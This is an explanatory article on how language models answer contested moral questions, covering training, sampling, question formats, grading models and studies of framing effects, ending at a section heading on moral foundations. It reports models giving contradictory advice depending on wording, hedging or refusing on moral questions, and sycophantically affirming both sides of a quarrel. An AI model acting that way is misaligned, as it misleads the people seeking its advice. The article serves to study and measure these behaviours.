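# How language models answer contested moral questions: stated opinions, hedging and false balance

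## What can a language model do when asked a contested moral question?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. People ask products that run on such models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether abortion is permissible, whether the state may execute murderers, and whether it is wrong to eat meat. These are contested moral questions, meaning questions about what is right or permissible that informed people still disagree on after hearing the arguments and the facts. A model can reply with a verdict, which is a clear statement that one answer is right or better. It can also stop short of a verdict in several ways, and much of the research on the subject depends on distinguishing between them.

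### How a model produces its answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model an immense number of examples from across the internet. Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers when the prediction is wrong. This produces a base model, which continues text. After the words "Is abortion wrong?" a base model might write an answer, the next item of a questionnaire, or an argument like those on internet forums.

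Post-training is the later training that shapes how a model behaves towards users. Developers train the model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, often according to human raters' preferences. If raters prefer a calm survey of opinions to a flat "yes", the model becomes more likely to give surveys. Developers can also target such behaviour directly. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company has rewarded in its model since early 2024, one of which is to discuss perspectives on abortion and gun control without taking a side. Whether a model gives a verdict therefore depends partly on its developer's earlier decisions.

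The finished model writes its reply one token at a time, and each choice involves chance. Suppose a reply has begun "Eating meat is", and the model gives the next word a probability of 0.5 for "not", 0.3 for "wrong" and 0.2 for "sometimes". The program draws a word in those proportions, so the same question can get a different answer on the next try. A setting called temperature (T) changes these probabilities. The program raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "not" rises from 0.5 to about 0.66. At zero, the program always takes the most likely word.

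Researchers often set the temperature to zero because it makes their results repeatable. But at zero, a model that narrowly favours "not" looks the same as one that would write it every time. A single answer at a higher temperature is worse, since it may be unusual for that model. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed twelve papers that had given language models the same political questionnaire. Eight of them did not report their settings, and six of those eight had very likely used a single answer to each question, generated at a non-zero temperature.

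Most people use language models through products in which a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts, shapes the replies. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. A model asked whether it believes in affirmative action should by default present the arguments of supporters and critics. If a business that builds on the model has instructed it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, its reply should begin with "No". A study that queries a model without a system prompt may therefore get an answer that users of the product would never see. Some current systems also generate a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before the answer.

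For these reasons it is safer to speak of a model's stated position, meaning the answer it gives when asked, without claiming that it believes that answer. Röttger and colleagues write of opinions "manifested in" models and avoid saying that models have them. They draw on an account by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who compare a chatbot to a role-player that can produce many characters, with no reason to treat any one of them as the real one. Röttger and colleagues do not conclude that every answer is arbitrary. Post-training gives a model default behaviour, so it makes sense to ask what position the model states by default.

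The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, a critical commentary on Anthropic's written principles for its model, argues that a next-token predictor produces statistical output and exercises no independent judgement. This claim is about what happens inside the model, so counting the model's answers cannot confirm or refute it. Measurements of the positions a model states do not depend on whether the claim is true.

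### Factual, agreed and contested questions

"Did human activity cause the recent warming of the climate?" is a factual question, and the answer is clearly yes. "Was slavery wrong?" is a moral question on which nearly everyone agrees. "Is abortion permissible?" is a contested moral question. A reply that gave equal room to both sides would mislead people about the climate and treat the wrongness of slavery as an open question, but it might be fair on abortion.

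The Model Spec draws similar lines. A model should answer whether the Earth is flat with evidence, state clearly that slavery is wrong, and give context on whether euthanasia should be legal without taking a stance. In a deliberately easy case, whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should say yes, and OpenAI marks a reply about "many differing perspectives" as a violation. These rules are poor evidence of what a model writes, because OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as partly a target and says the company's models do not yet fully meet it.

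Nobody has a precise test for whether a moral question is contested. Slavery had educated defenders for centuries. Eating meat is ordinary in most countries, but many moral philosophers think it is hard to justify. Anyone who builds a set of "contested" questions has to decide whose disagreement counts, and that decision affects the results because it determines which questions a model is asked.

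Many real questions also mix facts with values. Capital punishment, for example, raises the factual question of whether executions deter murder and the moral question of whether the state may kill a guilty person who no longer threatens anyone. Evidence bears on the first, though it may be difficult to interpret, but crime statistics cannot settle the second. The Model Spec's sample reply on raising taxes on the wealthy has the same mixture. It covers revenue, investment and capital flight, which economists can study, and then fairness, which they cannot settle by study alone. A model can report firmly what the evidence supports and leave the moral weighing to the reader. It can also blur the two, presenting a well-supported factual claim as just another opinion.

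### The range of possible replies

The answers below are invented. All of them respond to the question "Is it wrong to eat meat?"

| Type of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "Yes. Animals suffer badly for it, and most people in rich countries could eat well without it." |
| Lean | "I find the case against eating meat somewhat stronger, though I wouldn't call the matter closed." |
| Conditional answer | "It is wrong if the animal came from a factory farm. If it lived well and died quickly, eating it is acceptable." |
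| Both-sides answer | "Critics point to animal suffering and the climate. Defenders point to nutrition, tradition and the special moral status of humans. People weigh these differently." |
| Refusal | "I can't discuss questions of personal ethics." |

Hedging means qualifying an answer so that it commits to less, for example with "it depends" or "some would argue". Neutrality means favouring no side, and a model's neutrality rate is the share of its answers that are neutral. False balance means presenting positions as equally well supported when they are not. A neutral answer can avoid false balance by accurately reporting that one argument has better support while leaving the verdict open.

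The conditional answer in the table makes two definite moral claims, and a reader could disagree with either. It is easy to confuse with a hedge such as "It depends on your values", which makes almost no moral claim. A lean is roughly a hedged verdict.

Real replies don't fit neatly into the table's categories. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models political and social propositions with a list of answers to choose from, then read 100 of the replies that failed to choose one. The model argued for both sides in 63 replies, argued for one side in 22, and refused to answer in only 6. Yet 95 of the 100 contained a statement that the model could not express an opinion, usually some version of "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". At least 17 of the 22 one-sided replies must therefore have included this disclaimer, which makes it a bad guide to whether a model has taken a side. The human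 coders disagreed on 18 of the 100 replies, and in 10 of those cases one coder saw a refusal where the other did not. The models all date from 2023, so the percentages are out of date, but anyone who sorts replies still faces the same difficulty.

Refusing and hedging are different behaviours, and newer models keep them separate. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) coded the wording of refusals from 16 models and found no hedging in any of them; the models declined with apparent certainty. Gemini 2.5 Pro also produced some alternative content in 67% of its refusals. On a moral question, such a reply could decline to judge and then survey opinions at length, so one study might classify it as a refusal and another as a both-sides answer.

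### How researchers put the question

The simplest format to score is the forced choice, in which the model must pick one of the listed options and may not abstain. Researchers can count the picks, compare models and build rankings, but they cannot tell whether a model would have favoured either option without being forced to choose. Röttger and colleagues object that researchers can conclude little from the side a model picks if they have to force it to pick one. In the Model Spec, one approved reply to a user who insists that the model choose a side in a debate is to flip an imaginary coin and announce the result. A study could mistake that random answer for the model's position. Still, some users do demand a one-word answer, and the forced choice is a realistic test of how a model responds to them.

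On an agreement scale, the model rates how far it agrees with a proposition. The Political Compass Test, the questionnaire in the review by Röttger and colleagues, has 62 propositions, such as that all authority should be questioned, and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It has no neutral option, so it is a forced choice with degrees of strength. A midpoint removes some of the pressure, but choosing it could mean that the model finds the arguments balanced, that it finds the question badly put, or that it has defaulted to caution.

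Expanded choice adds options that allow the model not to choose. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of answers to the abstract comparisons used one of these two options. A forced choice would have recorded all these answers as preferences. However, a "Depends" answer doesn't show what the choice depends on, so a model that could have stated a careful condition is scored the same as one that simply avoided choosing. If researchers then leave the neutral answers out of a ranking, as Mahajan and colleagues did, the ranking describes only the remaining comparisons.

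The same study separates stated from revealed preferences, as economists do. A model's stated preference is its answer when asked which value matters more, while its revealed preference comes from its choices in detailed scenarios where the values conflict. The scenarios show how a model applies a value to a case, though its choice is still text about an imagined situation.

In an open-ended format, the model writes freely and someone classifies the text afterwards. This format is the closest to ordinary use, and it leaves room for conditions, hedges and reasons that no list of options would contain. Free text is harder to classify than multiple-choice answers, and the prompt can still restrict what the model writes. When Röttger and colleagues moved from multiple choice to free text, they kept telling the models to take a clear stance so that they could compare the two sets of results.

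Users can ask a model to write something, such as an essay, a speech or a story. If they don't specify a position, the result shows which one the model supplies. A competent essay written at a user's request to argue against abortion shows only that the model is willing to write it, not what position the model would state as its own, though that willingness can matter a good deal to a user who needs the essay.

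Researchers test a model for even-handedness, which means giving requests from opposing sides the same quality of help, by using mirrored pairs of prompts. For example, one prompt asks for a persuasive essay in favour of a policy and the other asks for one against it. The researchers then compare the replies for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs over 150 topics, mostly from American politics, and scored them for even-handedness, for whether each reply acknowledged opposing views, and for refusals. This method can reveal a bias that direct questions miss, such as writing three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. It cannot show what the model would say if asked which side is right, because a model could write two excellent essays and then give a firm verdict.

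So each format measures something slightly different. The next section covers how much a model's answer can change between formats.

### Letting a second model do the grading

Most research teams can't read thousands of free-text answers, so they have another model, the grader, sort or score each answer according to instructions. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 label each text as agreeing with a proposition, disagreeing, or doing neither, and compared its labels with human labels for 200 texts. The labels matched in 99% of cases for one model's texts and 100% for the other's. But only 10 of the 200 texts belonged in the "neither" group, so the check gives little assurance about replies that withhold a verdict, which matter most here.

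Another common check is whether graders agree with each other. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models being tested, to grade even-handedness. Its grades agreed with GPT-5's on 92% of individual items and with Claude Opus 4.1's on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. The models are therefore consistent, but they could still be wrong, because graders that share a mistaken idea of balance will also agree often.

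Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes such a disagreement. In a check on 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed although one of them, while helpful and neutral in tone, had failed to engage with the request. Someone who asked for an argument and received generalities would probably not consider that equal treatment. This error is a problem for research on both-sides answers because a grader that treats a neutral tone as fair treatment will overlook evasion.

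A grader's instructions matter as much as the choice of grader. *Let Them Down Easy!*, a 2025 paper on how users react to refusals, has its grader sort replies into either full compliance or one of four refusal strategies, which include a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, and redirection to a related subject. It defines full compliance as a direct answer without "unnecessary limitations or hedging". This scheme suits requests that might be harmful, but on a question about abortion, the grader would have to decide whether a survey of both sides was necessary caution or an evasion, which is the point in dispute.

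A rubric can also contain an unstated answer to that dispute. *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025) scores replies to moral questions by whether they uphold principles such as care, fairness and liberty. Where two of the principles conflict, its rubric requires a good answer to reflect the "nuance and ambiguity" of the situation. A well-argued verdict can therefore score lower than a hedge, and a model's score will depend partly on whether it treats ambiguity as the right response.

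## Does a model's stated position depend on how it is asked?

A model's stated position often depends on how it is asked. Replacing "view" with "thoughts" has reversed a model's answer to the same moral proposition. Newer models differ widely in how much their answers shift, and the shifts occur mostly on questions where a model leans only weakly to one side.

### Forced choices, paraphrases and free text

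Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the Political Compass Test in January 2024, changing one feature of the prompt at a time. They first listed the four answer options without telling the models to pick one. Three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and the fourth did so once. The model that picked most often, a version of Mistral 7B, did so for 75.8% of the propositions. All twelve earlier papers in their review had tested some version of GPT-3.5, and ten had used prompts meant to force a choice, so the conclusions of those ten about its political views rested on answers it would almost never have given without being forced.

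The researchers then added instructions to choose an answer, worded at four levels of pressure. The mildest told the model to answer only with the label. The harshest added that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 almost never complied with any of them, while GPT-3.5 chose an answer on at least 80.6% of propositions. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped choosing when the prompt mentioned dire consequences. A comparison of models that uses only one such instruction therefore partly measures how each model responds to pressure.

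The researchers then wrote ten versions of the opening question for the two models that complied most, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, and kept everything else the same. The test scores respondents on an economic axis, where lower numbers are further left, and a social axis, where lower numbers are more libertarian. When the prompt asked how Mistral "perceives" the propositions instead of asking for its "perspective", its economic score moved from −3.6 to −6.0 and its social score from −5.2 to −3.5. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for 2020. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across the ten paraphrases, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. Both models still stayed in the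 left-libertarian quarter of the chart throughout.

In the last experiment the models wrote free text, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the proposition. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions when it picked from a list but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote freely. Mistral did the same on 23. Röttger and colleagues note that the changes tended to make both models look more right-wing and more libertarian. But every reversal ran from agreement to disagreement, so the multiple-choice format may simply have encouraged agreement regardless of the proposition. If so, the apparent political shift depends on how the test's propositions are worded. Even in free text, GPT-3.5 took both sides of 13 propositions depending on whether the prompt asked for, say, an opinion piece or a podcast contribution.

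Röttger and colleagues thought it plausible that later models, with more thorough post-training, would answer more consistently. Work since then only partly supports this, and some of it attributes a new kind of inconsistency to post-training.

### Answering "no" to both versions of a question

Language models tend to answer "no" both when asked whether someone should take an action and when asked whether they should take the alternative, so their advice depends on the wording. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. One question asks whether they leave the meeting to help, and the other asks whether they stay in the meeting rather than help. Since these are the only two options, a consistent adviser has to say "yes" to exactly one question. A model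 that answers "no" to both advises the person to stay in the first case and to leave in the second.

The example is based on research by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, they compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative American sample. The comparison used 13 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as medically assisted suicide and whistleblowing, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. On the dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

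Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. People have it too, but in the group problems it was much stronger in the models. When helping others required a change of course, the models and the human participants each chose to help about half the time. When helping meant carrying on as before, as in keeping a hated job that benefits many people, the four models chose to help 99.25% of the time on average, according to 404 Media, while people still did so about half the time.

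The roommate example illustrates the second finding. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, describes a preregistered study with 474 people in which most of the models, unlike the people, leaned towards "no" however the question was worded. A further study with 491 people found the same pattern in everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit. Human answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two ways of asking, while the models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

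Cheung and colleagues also looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the version post-trained for use as a chatbot, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases. Maier, quoted by Dolan, attributes the inconsistency to training towards what a company and its users consider good behaviour. Raters usually compare answers to the same question and do not see how the model would answer the reversed one, so contradictory advice can still look wise to them. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

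### Is it inaction, or the word "no"?

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, extended this kind of test from 13 pairs to 218. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether the driver will have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether the driver will stop them. Both versions have the same two possible outcomes, but if the driver does nothing, the deer is left alive in the first and killed in the second.

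| Friend waits: "Will you have your friend do it?" | Friend is about to act: "Will you stop them?" | What happens to the deer | How Lee and colleagues classify the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Suffers in the first version, dies quickly in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies quickly in the first version, suffers in the second | Action bias |
| Yes | No | Dies quickly in both | Consistent |
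| No | Yes | Suffers in both | Consistent |

The share of pairs in the top row ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. In each of the three families with a smaller and a larger model, the larger model had the lower rate; for Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49.1% to 11.0%. Gemini's low figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is, since it answered "yes" to both versions in 22.7% of pairs, more than any other model.

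These rates depend heavily on the choice of dilemmas, and the models look much more consistent on easy ones. To find hard dilemmas, Lee and colleagues had a language model answer in the role of five moral theories, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and kept only the scenarios where at least two roles consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models answered "no" twice in about 30% of these pairs, compared with about 12% in a sample of the rejected scenarios.

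However, the deer example cannot distinguish omission bias from a habit of answering "no", because "no" means doing nothing in both versions. A model with that habit but no preference for inaction would also fall in the top row. The roommate questions can distinguish the two, because answering "no" to staying in the meeting means getting up and leaving. Inaction bias predicts "no" and then "yes" there, while a habit of answering "no" predicts "no" twice. For the deer, a researcher would need to add a question such as "Will you leave the deer as it is?", where "yes" means doing nothing. The figures from Lee and colleagues therefore show that models give incompatible answers to paired dilemmas, but they are weaker evidence that a preference for inaction is the cause.

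Lee and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to state a moral principle before answering, lowered the average rate of double "no" answers. Asking them to answer, argue against that answer and then answer again raised the rate, as did asking them to imagine the reversed version first. They suggest that models easily produce an early "no" when uncertain, and that the reasoning that follows then supports it. The prompts that lowered the rate also produced more double "yes" answers, so part of the gain came from replacing one inconsistency with another.

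### Splitting a yes-or-no answer into its parts

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, investigates what causes the "no" effect that Cheung and colleagues found. A model that answers "no" to "Do you approve?" may be favoring the verdict of disapproval, the word "no", or, if the prompt ends with "Answer yes or no", the option listed second. Reversing the question changes which verdict each word and position stands for, so comparing the two answers cannot show which of the three caused the inconsistency.

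His method compares pairs of questions about one course of action, such as sacrificing one person to save several. Let p₊ be the share of answers that favour the course when "yes" is the word that favours it ("Do you approve?"), and p₋ the share that favour it when "no" does ("Do you oppose?"). Two quantities follow:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

The score z estimates the model's stance, from −1 (always against) to +1 (always in favour), with the effect of the wording cancelled out. The score b measures the effect of the wording, with the stance cancelled out. For example, a hypothetical model that favours the sacrifice in 40% of its answers to "Do you approve?" and 80% of its answers to "Do you oppose?" has a z of 0.2, which is mildly in favour, and a b of −0.4, which is a strong tendency to answer "no". Someone who asked only the first question would conclude that the model opposes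 the sacrifice.

Huang then prints the options in the other order. If b is −0.4 when "yes" comes first and −0.2 when "no" comes first, half the difference, −0.1, is the effect of position, a pull towards the last option. The average, −0.3, is what remains once the effect of order is removed. To see whether this remainder comes from the word or the verdict it expresses, he replaces "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B and varies which label stands for which answer. He uses "verdict attachment" for any pull that persists. A model with positive verdict attachment tends to give the affirmative answer whatever its label, so it tends to approve when asked if it approves and to oppose when asked if it opposes.

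The study applied the design to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations, with 20 well-known dilemmas and 1.35 million answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest effect, a b of −0.91 on a scale that ends at −1. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and position for −0.21, while the model's verdict attachment was indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, had almost no effect by the same measure, at −0.08, but it had the largest verdict attachment in the study, +0.42. This did not show up in the yes-or-no test, possibly because a pull towards the word "no" offset it. Claude Sonnet 5 had a milder form of the same pattern, with +0.26 and +0.32 in two configurations. An auditor who only reversed the question would have ranked Luna among the most consistent models and Sonnet 4.5 as the worst.

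Reasoning before answering helped unevenly. When Sonnet 4.5 reasoned at length, the apparent effect moved 0.70 towards zero. As Luna's reasoning effort rose, the apparent effect hardly changed, but its hidden verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22.

The inconsistency that Cheung and colleagues found persists in models more than a generation newer than the ones they tested. All 23 configurations had at least one measurable pull of this kind. The newer models do not share a general bias towards "no", since some lean towards the affirmative and the mixture differs from one model to the next. Even the large negative effects mostly reflect a preference for a particular word and a position on the page, so they are poor evidence of moral caution. The earlier finding about inaction is unaffected, because Huang labels each course of action by whether it follows cost-benefit reasoning or a moral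 rule and does not test whether models favour doing nothing.

His study also gives some reason to think that the models have stable positions. They rated each course of action and its alternative on numerical scales, and the resulting stances differed little across 24 variations of scale, direction and wording. In another test, the models described in their own words what they would do, and a second model recorded which course they had chosen. The median correlation between these decisions and the ratings was 0.87. For these dilemmas at least, the models' yes-or-no answers were much less stable than their written decisions or ratings. However, the main analysis uses only 18 of the dilemmas, and these are familiar from the literature, so they may have been in the models' training data.

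### Adding "not", changing the labels

Agree-or-disagree questions have this problem too. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models whether they agreed with proposals, such as that a hospital should override a patient's refusal of treatment. They then asked about the same proposals with "should not". They used 14 dilemmas and collected 30 answers for each version. Four small open models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, endorsed the proposed action 24% of the time in the plain version and 77% of the time in the negated one, where disagreeing with the statement counts as endorsing the action. In a more complicated version ("They should not pursue this goal if it means they must do this"), the figure reached 100%.

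The models gave practically the same answer to both versions, as though the word "not" were absent. They agreed with "should" 24% of the time, which means they disagreed with it 76% of the time, and they disagreed with "should not" 77% of the time. This suggests that the jump from 24% to 77% does not reflect a change of mind.

A person can consistently reject both "they should" and "they should not" if they think the action is permissible but optional. Elkins and Chun checked a sample of replies by hand and found only one such judgement among 198, so this can't explain much of the swing. They also found that counting only "agree" and "disagree" overstated real endorsement by 38%, because hedged answers and abstentions were counted as one or the other. In 13% of the sampled replies, the reasoning contradicted the decision. The commercial models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5,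 were mostly steadier, but agreement among the models fell from 73% on the plain proposals to 59% on the negated ones.

Changing only the labels on the options can also change a model's answers. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) used dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. Takemoto concluded that models shared broad human preferences, such as sparing people over pets and more lives over fewer, though Llama 2 and PaLM 2 differed from humans on some preferences. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 50,000 scenarios and got practically the same results. Oh and Demberg then renamed the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". With the new labels, the model either failed to give a valid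 answer or nearly always chose (B), and its apparent preferences reversed on almost every dimension, including age, sex and social status.

Oh and Demberg found that the procedure for generating the scenarios had spread the characteristics unevenly between the two options, which can make a habit of choosing (B) look like a set of values. If the second option more often spares the young, for instance, a model that always picks it will seem to value young lives more. After the researchers balanced the data, some models had no significant preference on several dimensions. The same models did well, under every wording, on scenarios without a real dilemma. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models may not choose (B) so consistently, but this imbalance would distort results from any model that leans even slightly towards one option.

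### Retelling the same conflict

Most people who bring a moral problem to a chatbot tell a story about themselves from their own side. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 such stories from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and strangers decide who was in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judged each original story and eleven rewritten versions of it. They could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or give no verdict.

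Trivial edits, such as changing the weather or deleting a sentence, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is little more than chance variation, since the models contradicted themselves in 4% to 13% of cases when they judged the identical text again. Changing the point of view altered 24.3%. These rewrites also dropped the forum's jargon and told the story either in the first person, ending with "Am I at fault?", or in the third person, about "the main person". In both versions, the models shared out blame or excused everyone more often than they did with the original text. The forum's style may prompt models to name a culprit, as its users tend to do, but the study doesn't isolate that effect.

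Verdicts that blamed only the other party changed in 8.9% of cases, compared with 54.0% for verdicts that nobody was at fault. Reasonable people would presumably also disagree about the no-fault cases, which are the closest in this data to contested moral questions.

The instructions around the story mattered as much as its point of view. In a smaller sample, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that 22.8% of verdicts changed when they asked for the explanation before the verdict, and 22.5% changed when they moved the same instructions into the system prompt. When they removed the instructions and pasted in only the story, as an ordinary user might, 55.0% changed. The share of replies that blamed the narrator dropped from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% gave no verdict. Some of that change must be classification error, since another model had to sort the free text into five categories, and even two human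 readers agreed on only 66.1% of a sample. But they agreed on 88.7% when the question was just whether the reply blamed the narrator, so the drop in blame is probably real, and models may blame narrators less often in ordinary chats than in benchmarks.

### When the user has already taken a side

Narrators also hint at the answer they want. In some of their rewrites, van Nuenen and Sachdeva added one sentence to test for sycophancy, which is when a model tells users what they want to hear. These sentences changed 10.8% of verdicts overall. When the narrator reported that most people thought they had overreacted, blame for the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points. This may be sycophancy towards an apologetic user, or a sensible use of new information, because the opinion of people who know the situation is some evidence of who was at fault.

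The models blamed narrators more when the narrators defended themselves, whereas sycophantic models would have sided with them. In one story, a man's girlfriend, who gets anxious after caffeine, asked him to make her Earl Grey, and he tried to nudge her out of it. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody. When the story ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of the usual question, three of the four blamed him, and Claude called him paternalistic. Across all the stories, sentences of this kind raised blame for the narrator by 1.9 points.

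Models may still favour whoever is telling the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite work by Cheng and colleagues in which models, given opposing framings of conflicts from the same forum, affirmed both perspectives in nearly half of the cases. Two flatmates who each describe their quarrel to a chatbot could therefore both conclude that they were right. Some of these double endorsements may be defensible, because both people in a quarrel may have behaved acceptably, and a model could consistently tell each of them so. But if one flatmate says the other owed an apology and the other denies it, the model cannot be right to agree with both. A test that presents each conflict from only one side cannot detect this inconsistency.

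### What a study has to vary

Before reporting that a model holds, say, that eating meat is wrong, a researcher needs at least to repeat the identical question. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times running on 96.1% of the Reddit stories and DeepSeek V3 on 86.6%, so a change of a few per cent in either model's verdicts after a rewording means little. The researcher then needs the reversed question ("Is eating meat acceptable?"), both orders of the options and at least two sets of labels, which makes eight versions. With five paraphrases of each version and ten repetitions, a single moral question takes 400 answers. These are easy to collect by computer, but most published questionnaires have used far fewer.

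Consistent answers across different ways of asking can still mislead if the questions are too easy. Huang found that a model's answers to a reversed pair of questions agree when it leans heavily to one side and differ when it is close to undecided. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and shifted very little, which is good evidence of stability. Gemini 3 Flash had a similarly small average shift, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and further analysis suggested two large effects in opposite directions. Stability tests should therefore include some questions on which the model is close to undecided.

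Studies should also record the reasoning setting and how often the model actually reasoned, because the setting's name can mislead. At "low" effort, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99.1% of calls, so a comparison of "no reasoning" with "low reasoning" would have tested two nearly identical conditions.

Any study of this question should include free-text replies, with a category for those that take no position. In Huang's data, two grading models agreed on 99.3% of the free-text decisions, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the reply had committed to a course of action. Elkins and Chun found that their grading model labelled abstentions as "agree" or "disagree", and concluded that it could not replace human readers. A model that reliably identifies which side a reply takes can still misjudge whether it takes a side, so human readers are most useful for replies that hedge.

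For questions about people's own conduct, the researcher should also have each party tell the story, with and without a declared opinion, and should include the story with no instructions. Röttger and colleagues recommend local claims, which apply only to the setting that produced the answers. An example is "In blog posts written on request, this model usually argues that eating meat is acceptable." If the answers still divide after the researcher has balanced the wording, order and labels, the researcher can report how they divide but can't attribute a single stated position to the model on that question.

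## Which moral and political positions do models state?

In the writing and survey answers researchers have collected, most language models support same-sex marriage, oppose the death penalty, and take more liberal positions on healthcare and climate than the average American voter. On moral dilemmas, several large models from different developers have tended to choose the same action. Both patterns have exceptions, and the political lean varies by issue. It is also much harder to find when models vote on court cases than when they answer a survey.

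### Clear and ambiguous dilemmas

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 28 models using MoralChoice, a set of 1,367 short scenarios that each offer two actions. In 687 scenarios, the right choice is clear. For example, a driver who sees a pedestrian crossing can slow down, or accelerate and hit them. Three annotators judged each clear scenario, and the researchers dropped any that a majority found ambiguous. In the other 680, there are objections to both actions. One asks whether to help a terminally ill mother who is in constant pain and wants to die. The researchers wrote 100 of these by hand, used a language model to generate more, and decided themselves which to keep. The label "ambiguous" therefore rests on their judgement rather than on a survey showing that people disagree.

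To measure a model's uncertainty, they asked it the same thing many times. Every scenario had six forms, made from three ways of wording the question and two orders of the actions. For the ambiguous scenarios they collected ten answers to each form at a temperature of 1, which makes 60 per scenario. If p is the share of answers that choose the first action, the uncertainty is the entropy of the split:

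H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when every answer chooses the same action and 1 when the answers divide evenly. An 80/20 split gives 0.72, and the researchers set the threshold between certainty and uncertainty at about this value.

The pooled figure can mislead. A model that always picks whichever action comes first will split its 60 answers evenly and have an entropy of 1, even though it gives the same answer every time to any single form of the question. Scherrer and colleagues therefore also calculated the entropy within each form and compared the forms with each other. On the clear scenarios, three small OpenAI models looked uncertain because their answers changed with order and wording. A few small models from Google and BigScience gave varying answers within every form.

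Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios. The exceptions often involved sport or games. For instance, at least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred to fake a foul in basketball, and at least seven preferred to take a shortcut in a marathon. In the ambiguous scenarios most models were uncertain, but seven showed a clear preference in most cases, with an average entropy of 0.7. Four of these seven (GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2) preferred largely the same actions. Any two of them correlated at 0.75 or higher, while none correlated above 0.28 with any open model in the comparison. All four would refuse to help the mother die, and they would continue a revolution against an oppressive regime even though people would be imprisoned or killed.

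Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences gave these models leanings that carried over to ambiguous cases. This explanation fits the pattern, but these models were also among the largest in their families, so size could be part of the cause. The survey also required models to choose an answer. When a model declined, the researchers told it not to reply that it was a language model and couldn't judge moral questions. If it still gave no valid answer to one form of a scenario, they recorded an even split for that form. A model that firmly refused to judge would therefore have looked undecided.

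All 28 models are now outdated. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reuses the scenarios, but only to measure how similar two models are by how often they make the same choice, so it does not update the findings about which actions models prefer.

### Six moral foundations

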